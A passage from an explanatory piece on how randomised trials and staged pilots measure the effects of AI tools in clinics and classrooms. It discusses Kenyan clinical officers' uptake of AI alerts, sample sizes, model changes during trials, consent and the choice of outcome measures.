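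The tool improved the written records. Reviewers who examined 2,000 visits were more likely to judge the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the officer had AI, with odds about 1.7 times as high for each. Better writing may explain part of this, since officers could copy the AI's suggestions straight into their notes. The median patient satisfaction score was 4 in both groups.

The first study correctly predicted that clinicians' recorded decisions would look better, but it couldn't show whether patients would recover more often. Some of the benefit may have been lost in how officers responded to red alerts. Physicians judged the AI's advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92% of the 1,000 alerts they reviewed. Officers followed it fully in only 20% and partly in another 57%, and the physicians considered the officer's response unjustified in 72%. As in the medical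 scenario experiment, good advice from the model often didn't lead to a good decision.

Even a trial this large can miss a rare but important benefit. Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, told Michigan Public (2026) that AI Consult had helped her catch a possible heart defect in an infant, which a specialist then confirmed. "That child would have just gone home," she said. If the tool catches one such case in every 5,000 visits, the AI group would have included about one. That case could matter more to a family than anything else in the results, but it would barely change the failure rate. However, Njeri can't be sure what she would have done without the tool, and the programmers in METR's study were also confident about how much AI had helped them.

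### Starting with a staged pilot

A randomised trial exposes thousands of people to a new system at once, which may be too many if it could harm them. A staged pilot starts more slowly and relaxes human checks as experience grows. Suppose a company wants its AI to prescribe acne treatments without a visit to a doctor. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. A doctor must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, a doctor reviews each decision afterwards, and from then on checks a weekly sample.

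The early stages can catch common mistakes while a physician can still stop the prescription. If the AI makes a certain error with one patient in 100, there is a 63% chance that it will appear at least once in the first 100 patients. If the error affects one patient in 1,000, the chance is only 39% after 500 patients. The physician also has to notice the error, and the record they check may not show an allergy that the patient forgot to mention.

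This pilot has no comparison group, so it can't establish that patients benefit. Acne often improves or gets worse on its own, and even a high approval rate would only show that the AI prescribes much as a physician would. To find out whether the service helps, the company could randomly offer some applicants the AI and others an ordinary appointment, then compare their skin and any side effects a few months later. Patients who would otherwise have waited weeks for an appointment might benefit even if the prescriptions were identical.

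### Cost, delay and changing models

Small effects take many patients to detect. Penda would have needed roughly 42,000 patients to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1.5%, more than four times as many as for a fall to 1%. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting a modest difference in deaths and hospital stays would have taken more than 100,000. They decided not to extend the trial. The AI cost only about four US cents per patient, so nearly all of such a trial's cost comes from recruiting patients and following them up.

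The model has usually changed by the time a trial's results appear. Penda's trial used a version of GPT-4o from May 2025, and its results appeared in *Nature Medicine* more than a year later. Agweyu and colleagues describe their result as a benchmark for its time and expect newer models to do better. Newer models will probably give better advice, but it is less certain that officers will follow a larger share of it.

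Researchers can freeze the model for the length of a trial or let it change. Google let it change in Sierra Leone, where students used Gemini 2.5 Pro for the first six weeks and Gemini 3.0 Pro for the last three. This reflects how schools use a product, but the result is an average over two models. In Tennessee, Khan Academy made Khanmigo open automatically starting in January 2026. Oreopoulos and Low found no sign that students sent more messages afterward. A better model might not have made much difference either, since most of the students weren't asking it anything.

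A finding about how people use AI may therefore still hold after the model in the trial is replaced. Local conditions limit how widely both kinds of finding apply. Penda already audited its clinicians regularly, so it had less room to improve than a clinic without such checks. Maryland's students could presumably use other chatbots whichever group they were in, so the trial measured the effect of adding one more assistant.

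### Consent and the choice of outcome

People in a trial usually have to agree to take part, and how much this affects the result depends on how many refuse and who they are. In Kenya, 322 of 10,913 eligible patients declined, about 3%, which is too few to change the result much. Refusals affected METR's result more because they were closely connected with what it wanted to measure. Consent also takes work when the participants are children. In Sierra Leone, researchers obtained consent from parents and teachers, and agreement from the students.

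Researchers still decide what counts as success. The same Tennessee trial found an effect of 0.06 to 0.08 SD for everyone assigned to the program, and an implied 0.14 SD for a student who took part for a full year. Khan, who founded Khan Academy, prefers the higher figure and writes in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, "That's the number I want to anchor on." It is the better estimate for a student who will attend every session. The lower figure averages in students who ignored the software, but also those who had improved enough to leave the remedial classes, who made up 40% of the sample by the last term. A district deciding whether to buy the program for all its struggling students should still start with the lower figure, because some of those students will also leave or skip sessions.

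Neither figure measures what the students wanted. In Maryland, about 74% of requests to the assistant were for information, explanations or solutions, and fewer than 1% were for feedback on the student's own work. A student who wanted to finish an assignment before going to work may have got what she wanted, but her grade wouldn't show it. The university has good reason to care more about learning than convenience, but it could ask students at the start of term what they hope to get from the assistant, and at the end whether they got it.
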